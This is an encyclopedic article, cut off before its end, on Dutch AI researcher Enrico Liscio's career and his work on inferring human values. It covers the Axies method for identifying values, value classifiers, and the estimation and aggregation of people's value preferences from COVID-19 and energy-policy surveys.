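# Enrico Liscio's career and his research on inferring human values for AI

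## Liscio's career, supervisors and the idea of value inference

Enrico Liscio is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher in the Netherlands who studies how computer systems can work out what people value. He works in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and much of his material is people's written reasons for their choices, such as why a citizen prefers one energy policy to another. In 2024 he completed a doctorate at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) on *value inference*, the task of working out which values matter to people and how they rank them, based on what they do and say.

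Value inference is part of value alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. A system can hardly act on people's values before it knows what they are, and Liscio (2024) treats identifying them as a research problem of its own in the doctoral thesis *Context-specific value inference via hybrid intelligence*. People disagree about what matters most, and the same person may prioritize different values in different situations, so an AI agent (a program that acts with some independence) has to learn people's priorities by interacting with them.

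### Education and posts

Liscio earned a bachelor's degree in Automation Engineering from the University of Bologna in 2015 and a master's in Systems and Control from TU Delft in 2017, both cum laude. He held an excellence scholarship from Delft's Robotics Institute for the master's. According to his CV, he did a graduate internship during the master's at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, where he worked on robots that grasp objects in cluttered surroundings.

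After graduating, Liscio joined Fizyr, a Delft company, where he developed computer vision software for automation and logistics using deep learning, a technique that trains large neural networks on examples. He worked there for two and a half years as a developer and technical project lead, according to his TU Delft staff profile.

Liscio began his PhD in 2020 in TU Delft's Interactive Intelligence Group, where he switched from working with images to working with text. In 2021 he gave a talk at IIIA-CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council's AI institute in Barcelona, and in 2022 he returned as a visiting researcher there and at the University of Barcelona. TAILOR, a European network for trustworthy AI, paid for the visit through its Connectivity fund. The visit was meant to lay the foundations of value inference with a group from another field, and it led to the framework paper described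 below.

Liscio also won most of his prizes in 2022. At HHAI, a conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence, he won the best poster award and shared the best paper award, and another paper he co-authored was a finalist. He defended his thesis in 2024, again cum laude. The committee included Ibo van de Poel of TU Delft, Piek Vossen of VU Amsterdam, Pınar Yolum of Utrecht University and Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University (Liscio, 2024).

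Since then Liscio has worked as a postdoctoral researcher at TU Delft, also collaborating with Tobias Blanke of the University of Amsterdam. He studies how news outlets frame values such as freedom and security, and whether those frames change what the public thinks and does. In *About Me*, Liscio also mentions more practical partnerships, with Populytics and the Haagse Hogeschool on constructive online conversations between citizens, and with the KinderTelefoon, a Dutch helpline, on the psychological needs of children and adolescents.

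On 16 July 2026, Liscio received a Veni, a personal grant that lets researchers who have recently taken a PhD pursue their own ideas for three years. VU Amsterdam's *Veni Research Grant for AI Scientist Enrico Liscio* (2026) announced that the Dutch Research Council (NWO) would fund his project on AI systems that learn during a conversation what matters to the user. VU Amsterdam gave no figure for his project, but University of Amsterdam's *Veni grants for 28 UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers* (2026) reports that the round included 205 grants of up to €320,000 each. According to University of Groningen's *Veni-grants for 21 UG researchers* (2026), NWO judges the proposal's quality, novelty and likely scientific or social impact, as well as the quality of the researcher.

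TU Delft lists Liscio as a postdoctoral researcher in the Interactive Intelligence Group, and a March 2026 paper he co-wrote, *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), gives his address as Delft. VU Amsterdam's Veni announcement did not name a post. It may well precede a move there, but that would be a guess.

### Two projects and the people in them

Two Dutch research programmes have funded or hosted most of this work. The first in Liscio's career is Hybrid Intelligence, which includes both the PhD and the postdoc. *Hybrid intelligence* means humans and AI working together so that each supplies what the other lacks, and the project applies the idea well beyond values. According to one of its vacancies, VU Amsterdam's *PostDoc in Hybrid Intelligence*, the project was recruiting about 30 PhD students and postdocs. The advertised job was to combine a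 language model with a long-term memory so that a conversational system could consider a person's history when giving, for example, medical advice.

The AlgoSoc (Public Values in the Algorithmic Society) consortium studies what happens to public values when courts, hospitals and the media hand decisions to automated systems, and how laws and governance might protect those values. NWO funds it from October 2022 to October 2032, according to the project description *Public Values in Algorithmic Society AlgoSoc*. Liscio's research on news framing fits its work on the media.

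The senior figure among Liscio's co-authors is Catholijn Jonker, who holds positions at Delft and Leiden. In the propositions that accompany the thesis, Liscio names Jonker as *promotor*, the Dutch term for the professor formally responsible for a doctorate. Judging by the papers, Liscio's closest collaborator is Pradeep Murukannaiah of TU Delft. Liscio lists 17 papers up to 2025 in *Publications*; Murukannaiah is a co-author of all of them and Jonker of 14.

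Luciano Cavalcante Siebert worked mainly on estimating individual people's priorities. Siebert led the 2022 paper that first did this using both survey respondents' choices and their written reasons, and co-led the fuller journal version, *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025).

Michiel van der Meer studies disagreement. He helped to develop Axies, Liscio's method for drawing up a list of relevant values, and led the work on HyEnA, in which people and software together extract the arguments from a large body of opinions. The HyEnA paper won the HHAI prize. His Leiden thesis, *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (van der Meer, 2025), is on the same theme. So is his and Liscio's 2026 paper with Urja Khurana, which is about how to evaluate language models on questions that have several defensible answers.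 Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and proposed seven criteria, including that a model should represent minority views and that its output should match how common each opinion is.

The Barcelona group supplied the mathematics for combining priorities. Its members are Roger Lera-Leri, Filippo Bistaffa and Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar at IIIA-CSIC and Maite Lopez-Sanchez at the University of Barcelona. Lera-Leri and colleagues had already devised a way to compute a group's consensus under different ethical principles and tried it on answers to a European survey of values. Liscio later joined them on a 2024 paper that applies such methods to decision support.

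### Values, preferences and contexts

In this research, a *value* is an abstract motivation, such as safety or freedom, that drives a person's opinions and actions. People seldom name their values. Someone who argues about immigration may be weighing fairness against loyalty to their own group without using either word. In his language research, Liscio tries to detect such unstated conflicts.

Most people hold most of the common values to some degree, but they differ in their *value preferences*, the relative importance they give to different values. Researchers usually represent these as a ranking. Two people may both care about freedom and safety but vote differently on a lockdown because one ranks freedom first and the other ranks safety first.

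A *context* is the decision situation in which values are at stake, for example which COVID-19 measures to relax first. Liscio's focus on context departs from a long tradition in psychology, whose best-known instrument, the Schwartz value list, contains general values meant to hold across cultures and situations. In his seminar *Estimating Context-Specific Values from Natural Language* at the Barcelona institute, Liscio argued that such lists are not enough to understand people's decisions or to build agents that act on people's values. A person may generally prefer freedom to safety but reverse the order in a pandemic. Some general values may also be irrelevant to a particular decision.

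### The three steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest statement of the programme. This short paper sets out a framework for systems in which people, organisations and software agents interact. It appeared in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. It is a research agenda, so evidence that any part of it works has to come from other papers.

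Liscio and colleagues prefer observing people's behaviour to asking them about their values because, they argue, questionnaires tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do in real life. Since the same action can serve quite different values, they count both people's actions and their justifications for them as behavioural data. For example, a vote for a policy is an action, and a comment explaining the vote is a justification.

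From these data the framework proceeds in three steps.

| Step | Question | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value identification | Which values are relevant to this context? | Actions and justifications | A list of values |
| Value preference estimation | How does each person rank them? | The list, and one person's actions and justifications | A ranking for each person |
| Value preference aggregation | Which ranking best represents the group? | All the individual rankings | One or more group rankings |

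*Value identification* comes first because the other steps need a list of values. Experts draw up the existing lists without involving the people whose values are in question, and these lists are often too general to help with a concrete decision. Designers have developed methods that do involve those people, such as studying the users of a home energy system in their own surroundings, but these methods usually reach only small numbers. Liscio and colleagues ask for a list that a representative set of participants helps to make and that changes over time. They concede that their own earlier method falls short because a small group of experts identified the values and the public took part only passively, through opinions it had already written.

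*Value preference estimation* then ranks the listed values for one person. One established technique, inverse reinforcement learning, calculates which goals would explain a person's behaviour. But people make mistakes, so when someone acts against a value, an observer cannot easily tell whether they care little about it or chose badly. Critics have argued that an algorithm cannot recover both a person's rationality and their preferences from the same behaviour. Written justifications offer a second source of information, which is why language processing is such a large part of the programme.

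The last step, *value preference aggregation*, raises an ethical question that data cannot settle. A utilitarian method, as the paper uses the term, looks for the group ranking closest to the majority. An egalitarian method minimises the distance between the group ranking and the person furthest from it, so that a large majority cannot ignore a small minority. The two methods may give different results, and people may disagree about which principle is right. If the participants fall into two camps, a compromise may represent nobody, and it would be better to report two rankings.

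Splitting the task up like this lets specialists work on one problem at a time. It also shows how the steps depend on each other, which Liscio and colleagues describe as largely unexplored. For instance, a value missing from the list cannot appear in anyone's ranking, however good the estimation method is.

The doctoral research follows the same plan. In a one-page map of the framework, Liscio places Axies and a later comparison of general and context-specific values under identification. Next are two papers on *value classifiers*, language models that label the values or moral concerns in a text, which are needed for estimation. The work with Siebert covers estimation, and the collaboration with Barcelona covers aggregation. Liscio led most of the papers on identification and classifiers, while Lera-Leri led the one on aggregation.

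### One decision, from comments to a group ranking

Liscio and colleagues illustrate the framework with a government that consults the public on COVID-19 rules. The government wants the rules to follow people's values within hard limits, such as the number of intensive care beds. It opens an online platform where citizens, healthcare providers and small businesses discuss proposals and vote on them. The paper doesn't specify how one participant, Amber, votes, so suppose that she owns a café and votes to reopen restaurants first, commenting that her business will not survive another month.

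Identification starts with the whole discussion. People write about infections, loneliness, lost income and being told what to do, and the participants and the software use these comments to draw up a list of values: safety, social contact, economic security and freedom. The system then estimates how Amber ranks them. Her vote alone might suggest that she puts freedom first, but her comment points to economic security, so a method that used only the vote could easily get her ranking wrong.

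The system then combines everyone's rankings, and safety comes first in the group ranking. Amber's ranking is quite different. The difference may be real or may be an error, and the framework gives her a software agent to help her find out which. If the list lacks a value she cares about, the process returns to identification. If the system misinterpreted her behaviour, the problem is in estimation. If Amber disputes that she differs from the group at all, the aggregation needs to be rechecked.

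Amber's agent can show her which values it found in her arguments and ask why she voted for a particular proposal. Liscio and colleagues prefer such concrete questions to general ones about values, because people often do not know their own priorities until they have to think about a specific choice. They call this *self-reflection*. The second human contribution is *deliberation*, in which Amber discusses the matter with people whose values differ from hers. She may change her mind or persuade them that the system needs changing, for example because its language model handles a minority language badly or because an egalitarian method would be fairer than a utilitarian one.

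The framework uses hybrid intelligence to combine the work of software and human participants. Software can read thousands of comments, which no team of moderators could do at reasonable cost, but it cannot detect values that people have never put into words or have not yet worked out, so the participants supply those. Liscio and colleagues also insist that the relevant people take part in any adjustment of the system, so that its account of what the public wants does not change without their knowledge.

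Involving people in value inference creates difficulties. Participants can lie, and because the most extreme ranking has great influence under an egalitarian method, one false report may shift the result for everyone. Liscio and colleagues call for mechanisms that reward honesty. It is also unclear when to stop, since each round of reflection may change the rankings again, while a government has to decide at some point. They compare the stopping point to the moment in interview research when further interviews bring up nothing new, but leave the criterion for future work. They state more firmly that people must first agree to have a system infer their values and need an explicit way to contest its conclusions.

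## Finding the values that matter in a decision and recognising them in text

Designers who need a list of values for an AI system could use an existing one, most obviously the Schwartz value list. Its ten values are tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. Schwartz arranges them in a circle where neighbours, such as tradition and conformity, have similar effects on behaviour. A later version has 19 values. A lot of evidence supports the theory, which researchers have tested on hundreds of samples from 82 countries, according to *A value-based model of job performance*.

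Liscio accepts that general values help to explain broad tendencies, such as a person's attitude to immigration. For a single decision, though, even a relevant value may need a narrower definition. Privacy can mean being left alone, for example, but on social media the relevant meaning is control over one's data. In *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah give the example of a decision on green energy, where officials could ask residents whether they care more about security or self-direction, or about preserving the landscape or energy independence. Liscio and colleagues expect residents to find the second choice easier to justify, and officials to learn more from it.

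### How Axies works

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021), named after the Greek word for values, draws up a list of the values that matter in a decision from what people have written about it. Most people find it hard to think about values in the abstract, so Liscio and his colleagues asked a small group of annotators to read one opinion at a time and write down the value behind it.

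The main example is a survey on relaxing COVID-19 measures in the Netherlands. About 30,000 people took part between 29 April and 6 May 2020, during a partial lockdown. The survey was a *participatory value evaluation*, in which citizens see a set of policy options with their expected effects and choose a combination that respects the government's constraints. They can add a *motivation*, a written reason for a choice. One participant wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again because "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." Another, who wanted to lift all restrictions for people with immunity, wrote, "Someone's got to keep the economy going." The researchers used software to translate the motivations into English because not all the annotators were fluent in Dutch. After removing those without content, they had 59,461 motivations.

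Nobody could read every motivation, so software chooses which ones each annotator sees. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. The software can then calculate the distance between any two motivations, or between a motivation and a value. For each unread motivation, it finds the closest item among the motivations already shown to the group and the values already on the annotator's list. It then shows the motivation whose closest item is furthest away, a technique called *farthest first traversal*. Someone who has just read about loneliness in nursing homes is therefore unlikely to get the same complaint again. The software keeps one record for the whole group, which also reduces the overlap between what its members read.

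In this phase, *exploration*, each annotator works alone. After reading a motivation, they can add a value, with a name and some keywords, or revise one they added earlier. They often have to infer the value from the motivation. The software suggests five related words as keywords, and annotators can also call up motivations close to a value they have not yet worded well. They stop when they have read many motivations in a row without adding anything to their list, and a progress chart helps them judge this. For the COVID-19 survey, exploration took 69 minutes on average and produced about 11 values per annotator.

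The group then merges its lists, which is called *consolidation*. The software presents the two most similar values, and the people who wrote them explain what they meant. The group can merge the pair, reword one or both, or leave them as they are. Similar values are the most likely to merge, so starting with them shortens the list early and means fewer comparisons later. At the end, the annotators check each value against Schwartz's description of what a value is, except the requirement that it apply in every context. They also write a *defining goal* for each value, which is what a person who holds it wants to achieve. For example, economic prosperity has the keywords economy, stability and bankruptcy, and its goal is being able to afford what you need.

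Two groups of three annotators worked through the COVID-19 motivations separately. Consolidation took them 105 and 115 minutes, and they arrived at these lists:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| 1 | Well-being, safety, economic prosperity, being social, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, autonomy, care, control |
| 2 | Mental health, safety and health, economic security, acceptance of misbehaviour, pleasure, conformity, equality, belonging to a group, autonomy |

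### Axies compared with the Schwartz list

In *What values should an agent align with?* (2022), Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues compared Axies with the Schwartz list in three experiments with 80 participants. They added a second context, the future energy policy of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, using 3,221 motivations from a similar survey. In the first experiment, the same two groups each produced one list per context, four in all.

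The second experiment tested *specificity*, meaning how useful a value is for a particular decision. Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy served as policy experts. Without knowing which list each value came from, they rated from 1 to 5 whether knowing citizens' preferences about it would help a policy maker. The COVID-19 values scored significantly higher than the energy and Schwartz values for COVID-19 policy, and the energy values scored significantly higher than the other two groups for energy policy, with large differences in both cases. However, some individual values scored poorly for the policy area they came from. Control, from a COVID-19 list, scored below 3 for COVID-19 policy and above 3 for energy policy.

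This is the main evidence that Axies works as intended, and it comes from two raters. Both had already rated the Axies values for the 2021 paper, and someone familiar with research on values might well recognise Schwartz's ten. The Schwartz values also scored higher for COVID-19 than for energy, perhaps because the pandemic affected so many parts of life and a general list is better suited to broad decisions.

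In the third experiment, 72 online crowd workers rated how easy the values were to understand. The mean clarity rating was 4.41 out of 5 for the COVID-19 values and 4.11 for the energy values. The Schwartz values were about as clear as the COVID-19 values and significantly clearer than the energy values. Liscio and colleagues attributed the Schwartz list's clarity to years of refinement. The least clear value was distrust, from an energy list, which meant that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf. That meaning is hard to guess from the name. Workers were about equally good at telling values apart in all the lists.

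When workers labelled 100 motivations from each survey with the values they saw in them, they found values from the context-specific Axies lists more often than Schwartz values and agreed more about where they occurred. Average agreement on the Schwartz values was poor, and only two of the ten reached the level statisticians call fair. Many Axies values reached that level and a few did considerably better, although overall agreement was low for every list. Agreement probably matters more than clarity for an AI system, because a classifier learns from labels like these and learns little from contradictory ones.

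### How far the list depends on the annotators

Liscio and colleagues expected the lists from two groups to be consistent, with each value having a counterpart in the other list, though not identical. To check this, they looked at whether workers had given two values to the same motivations. Some matches were obvious, such as economic prosperity and economic security. Others had quite different names. One group's "planning for rainy days" matched the other's "technical reliability", since both concern preparing the energy supply for unforeseen events. In one case, equal opportunities and regional benefits in one list together covered what the other group called fairness.

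Every value had at least one counterpart, but the criterion was lenient, because a single shared motivation counted as a match. Liscio and colleagues did not test these matches statistically, and they call for better experiments. The lists also differ in ways that could affect a decision. For instance, only one COVID-19 list includes conformity.

The annotators were also very similar. All six were researchers working on values, highly educated, living in the Netherlands and aged between 20 and 35. However closely two such groups agreed, pensioners or people who left school at 16 might have found different values in the same motivations. The choice of survey also matters, because a list drawn from residents' opinions may miss what healthcare workers care about. Liscio and colleagues did not run Axies without the software, so it is unclear how much the selection of motivations contributes.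 Annotators reading a random sample might have produced much the same list.

### Value classifiers before current language models

Once there is a list of values, an AI system has to recognise them in new text, so that it can later use people's motivations to rank the values. Liscio's two main studies of value classifiers, from 2022 and 2023, used BERT, a 2018 language model that needs training on labelled examples, so their scores are now out of date.

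Both studies deal with the effect of context on language. Safety is about seat belts and speed limits when people discuss driving, but about masks and distancing when they discuss COVID-19. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) asked whether a classifier trained on some topics can handle another. This required texts on several topics with the same set of labels, so they used a collection of 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. The labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, which describes morality through five pairs of a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating.

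The researchers treated each topic in turn as new and trained classifiers in four ways. They scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the correct labels a classifier finds with how many of its own labels are correct. Micro-F1 gives common labels more weight, while macro-F1 counts every label equally and so shows how well a classifier handles rare ones. These are the averages over the seven topics:

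| Training data | New topic, micro | New topic, macro | Other six topics, micro | Other six topics, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other six topics only | 0.648 | 0.451 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| New topic only | 0.731 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.307 |
| Other six, then the new topic | 0.742 | 0.542 | 0.662 | 0.549 |
| All seven together | 0.735 | 0.533 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| None (calls every tweet non-moral) | 0.460 | 0.056 | 0.459 | 0.059 |

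A classifier trained only on other topics did much better on the new topic than one that labelled every tweet non-moral, so some moral language carries over between topics. Training on the other topics first helped mainly with rare labels. It also reduced the number of labelled tweets needed from the new topic. With 10% of them, a classifier trained this way did as well as one trained from scratch on 90%.

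Training on the new topic also caused *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier learning during later training. Micro-F1 on the other six topics fell from 0.734 to 0.662. Forgetting was worst when the new topic was a set of hate-speech tweets, most of which had no moral label. Macro-F1 on the other topics then fell by about 0.25.

Liscio and colleagues also examined the classifier's errors. Several people had labelled each tweet, and a label counted as correct if at least half of them chose it. In every setting, more than half of the errors matched the view of at least one annotator. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since the annotators often disagreed, but a majority label still hides readings that some people considered right.

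Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, examined what the classifiers had learned about each topic. Their method, Tomea, estimates how much each word pushes a classifier towards a label by comparing its predictions with and without the word, in many combinations with the other words. Adding up these effects over all the tweets on a topic gives a *moral lexicon*, a list of words with their impact on one label, such as betrayal. Tomea then compares the lexicons for the same label in two topics. If the lexicons share n words, with standardised impacts a₁ to aₙ in one topic and b₁ to bₙ in the other, the distance between them is:

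√[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²] / n

A large distance means that the same words point to betrayal more strongly in one topic than in the other. To compare two topics as a whole, Tomea squares the distances for all ten labels, adds them up and takes the square root.

The researchers checked these distances with 159 crowd workers. Each worker saw the ten most influential words for a label in three topics and judged which of two topics was more like the third. Three workers judged each of the 1,050 comparisons. Their agreement with Tomea varied by label but was similar across topics. The distances between whole topics also correlated strongly with how well a classifier trained on one topic performed on another. The workers saw only words that Tomea picked out, so their agreement supports the distance measure more than the lexicons. Someone planning to reuse a classifier could use Tomea to see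 where the new topic's moral language differs.

### Detection with newer models

Designers can now put a list of values into a language model's prompt and ask which ones a text expresses, without training the model on labelled examples. This suits context-specific lists, for which labelled text is scarce, but accuracy in published tests is still low.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested how well models detect the 19 values of the later Schwartz list in sentences from news articles and political manifestos. The best system, with a macro-F1 of 0.314, was DeBERTa, a fairly small model trained on labelled sentences and also given the surrounding document and short explanations of the values. The best large language model without such training scored 0.241. These scores are not comparable with those from 2022 because the task is harder. The values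 are closer in meaning, and about half of the sentences express none.

The large models were Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large, open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Yeste and Rosso call their scores a lower bound because they gave the models no worked examples and did not ask them to reason step by step.

In Yeste and Rosso's study, adding the whole document raised the score of the smaller DeBERTa model from 0.260 to 0.285 but lowered Qwen's from 0.215 to 0.171. Adding two passages from a small collection of definitions and guidelines helped every model. When Yeste and Rosso replaced these with random passages from the same collection, DeBERTa kept almost all of the gain, while Gemma lost most of it. Apparently DeBERTa, which had been trained for the task, benefited from seeing any of the definitions, whereas the untrained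 Gemma needed ones that fitted the sentence. This suggests that the keywords and defining goals could be worth including when prompting a language model with an Axies list, though nobody in these studies tried it.

### Readers who disagree

All these scores assume that a text has a correct set of values. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, including Liscio, tried instead to predict which values a particular reader would see in a text. Five computer science students labelled 50 motivations from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey with 20 general values based on Schwartz's theory. Their agreement was 0.01, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on general values had also been poor in the Axies experiments, which used motivations from the same survey. The students might have agreed more using a context-specific list, but they did not try one.

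The students also labelled each motivation's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, the four dimensions that give the paper its name. The researchers then asked a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict each student's value labels. Without any information about the student, it averaged an F1 of 0.217. It did best when shown the student's labels on all four dimensions for the motivation in question and several similar ones. The top score per student then ranged from 0.298 to 0.444. Labels on a single dimension did not improve the average, and 15 examples worked no better than 5 or 10.

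This is a pilot study with five readers and 50 texts. The student whose labels were easiest to predict also knew the most about value theory, so the method may work best for people with unusually systematic views. The model also needed the reader's other labels for the text it was judging, so a real user might find it quicker to say which values they saw.

If readers differ this much, a score based on majority labels can penalise a system for giving a reasonable minority reading. Khurana and colleagues include representing minority views among their seven criteria, and discuss measures that compare the spread of a system's answers with the spread of people's answers. Suppose three of five readers see security in a motivation and two see achievement. On these measures, a system that gives security 60% and achievement 40% would score better than one that is certain of security. Khurana and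 colleagues also want systems to present different views without overloading the user, and admit that this can conflict with representing every view.

Khurana and colleagues' main contribution is to distinguish two sources of disagreement. An input is *ambiguous* when it lacks information that a reader needs, and *polyphonic* when readers understand it but can reasonably judge it differently. The survey answer about keeping the economy going could be either. Readers may not know whether the writer fears for their own job or for the country's prosperity, which the writer could clarify. But readers who know which the writer means may still disagree about whether the motivation expresses security or achievement, and then a system should report both readings. They found that researchers studying evaluation have given this difference little attention. In this position paper, they did not test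 whether current models can tell the two cases apart.

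## Estimating each person's priorities and combining them

Once a system has a list of values and can recognise them in text, it can use a person's choices and the motivations written for those choices as evidence of how that person ranks the values. The two can conflict, as with Amber, the café owner whose vote suggested prioritising freedom but whose comment suggested prioritising economic security.

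Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, resolve such conflicts in favour of the motivation. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that a person who values something treats it as a reason when deciding what to do. In their example, Alice values online privacy but may still post a photo of her conference talk because recognition matters more to her there. But if privacy is never a reason for her decisions, she probably doesn't value it. The researchers therefore argue that when people choose by weighing their values, those values should appear in the reasons they give.

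This last step is open to doubt, because people can weigh something without writing it down, especially if it seems too obvious to mention. The premise also covers only choices people have thought about. In the 2025 journal version, Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the rival view that moral choices come from intuition. They say their aim is to support public participation, where deliberation helps make a decision legitimate, rather than to model individual moral decisions.

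### From points and reasons to a ranking

Both papers use the energy survey from Súdwest-Fryslân, which 1,376 people completed in April and May 2020. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options and could write a motivation for each option they gave points to. 876 people wrote at least one motivation. Four annotators found 18 values in the motivations, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

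They then built a table, the *value-option matrix*, with a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it is not. At the start everyone has the same table, in which a value is relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option express it. This is the journal version:

| Policy option | Average points | Values relevant at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five |
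| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | All five |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape |
| Focus on energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, self-determination |
| Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation |

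The method that uses choices alone gives each value the total points of the options it is relevant to:

U(v) = VO(v, 1) × c₁ + VO(v, 2) × c₂ + … + VO(v, n) × cₙ

Here VO(v, k) is the table's entry for value v and option k, and cₖ is the number of points the person gave that option. The method then ranks the values by score. A second method doesn't use the points and instead counts how often each value appears in the person's motivations.

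Three more methods start from the choices and use the motivations to correct them:

- MO compares a person's motivations with each other. Suppose the table links two values to two options, but the person mentions only the first value for one option and only the second for the other. MO then changes the entry for the unmentioned value to 0 in each case.
- MC compares the motivations with the current ranking. If a motivation mentions a value that ranks below an unmentioned one, MC treats the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that option and changes its entry to 0.
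- TB breaks ties. If two values have the same score and the person mentions only one of them, that one goes first.

MO and MC recalculate the scores after changing the table. The combined method applies MO, MC and TB in that order.

### An illustration with one participant

In an invented example, a village can buy green power from a national supplier (option A), put panels on residents' roofs (B) or build a village-owned solar field behind a row of trees (C). One participant gives 20 points to A, 50 to B and 30 to C. The participant's motivation for B is "I want to decide about my own energy", which expresses the value of self-determination. The motivation for C is "You wouldn't see it from the road", which expresses the value of landscape. The participant gives no motivation for A.

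| Value | Starting entries (A, B, C) | Score from choices | Entries after MO and MC | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 20 |
| Landscape | 0, 1, 1 | 80 | 0, 0, 1 | 30 |
| Self-determination | 0, 1, 1 | 80 | 0, 1, 0 | 50 |

Based on the participant's choices alone, cost-effectiveness ranks first and the other two values tie. Because the participant gave different reasons for B and C, MO removes landscape from B and self-determination from C. The scores become 100 for cost-effectiveness, 30 for landscape and 50 for self-determination. Cost-effectiveness still ranks above both values that the participant mentioned, so MC removes it from B and C. The final order is self-determination, landscape, cost-effectiveness, so TB has no ties to break.

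The value that came first is now last because the participant never mentioned it. The new ranking is right if cost didn't affect the decision, but wrong if the participant assumed that any sensible plan must be affordable.

### Checking the estimates against human judges

Two evaluators who knew the survey and had experience with values read participants' points and motivations, without seeing the methods' estimates. They compared up to four pairs of values per participant, judging which value the person ranked higher or whether the two were equal. The researchers chose these from pairs on which the methods disagreed. The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons, of which 766 remained after the researchers removed the "I do not know" answers. Both evaluators judged 269 of the same pairs and agreed on only 122 (45%). Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.247, which counts as fair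 agreement.

Liscio and colleagues reported that, on those 122 comparisons, the combined method's overlap with the evaluators was 2.64 times that of choices alone. Siebert and colleagues had reported 3.31 times. MC and the simple count of mentions also did well, while MO on its own did slightly worse than choices alone. The combined method was only slightly better than counting mentions, so nearly all the improvement came from reading the motivations rather than combining them with the points.

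The comparison also favoured the motivations in two ways. The evaluators had read them, so they were likely to agree with methods that rely on them. Choices alone were a weak basis for comparison, because the starting table links cost-effectiveness to every option. Cost-effectiveness therefore scored the full 100 points for every participant and always came first or tied for first. On average, leadership came first in the rankings from motivations but last in those from choices. Nobody asked the participants which ranking was right, though Liscio and colleagues say that would be the best test.

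One of the propositions accompanying Liscio's thesis holds that natural language justifications are necessary for estimating value preferences, but the survey shows at most that they help. Other researchers still work from behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to infer an agent's priorities from its choices, once the system has learned how far each option serves each value. The method assumes that the agent chooses rationally. People often don't, which is partly why Liscio turned to motivations.

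### How far to trust people's reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they make the choices they do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite classic research in which people's explanations reflected plausible theories about their behaviour, and a study in which people explained choices they had not made. In their own study, 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities of AI answers, such as factual accuracy, mattered to them, and then rated answers from 21 language models. The ratings were at least as closely related to an answer's length and formatting, which the questionnaire had not mentioned, as to text measures of the stated qualities.

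People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, but their general priorities did not predict this. This somewhat supports Liscio's preference for comments on concrete choices over questionnaires about abstract values.

People's explanations of their choices may also be less reliable when they give them later. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important factor in their preferences, though it had almost no relation to what they chose. They mentioned urgency in 66% of their reflections afterwards but in only about 20% of the justifications they gave when choosing. The Dutch participants wrote their motivations straight after dividing their points, so theirs are closer to the justifications given when choosing, which were more reliable. Both studies are about using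 AI, however, and people may be better or worse at understanding why they favour an energy policy.

### Choosing whom to question

If a person's choices and motivations conflict, the system could ask that person, but it cannot ask everyone. The 2025 paper therefore adds a *disambiguation strategy* for deciding whom to ask first. A value classifier labels the motivations, and the system computes two rankings for each participant, one from choices and one from motivations. It then measures the *Kemeny distance* between them, which adds 2 for each pair of values in opposite order and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. With five values, the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

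The system asks the participants with the largest distances whether it has labelled their motivations correctly. If it hasn't, their corrections become training data for the classifier. If the labels are right, the conflict is real, and participants can reflect on it and change their choices or add reasons. The system then recalculates everyone's distances and picks the next group.

Liscio and colleagues simulated this process using the existing labels as the participants' answers. The classifier was RobBERT, a Dutch model from 2020. It started with labels from 10% of the available participants, and each of five rounds added labels from 39 more (about 5%). The researchers compared the strategy with picking participants at random and with picking the motivations for which the classifier's predictions were least certain.

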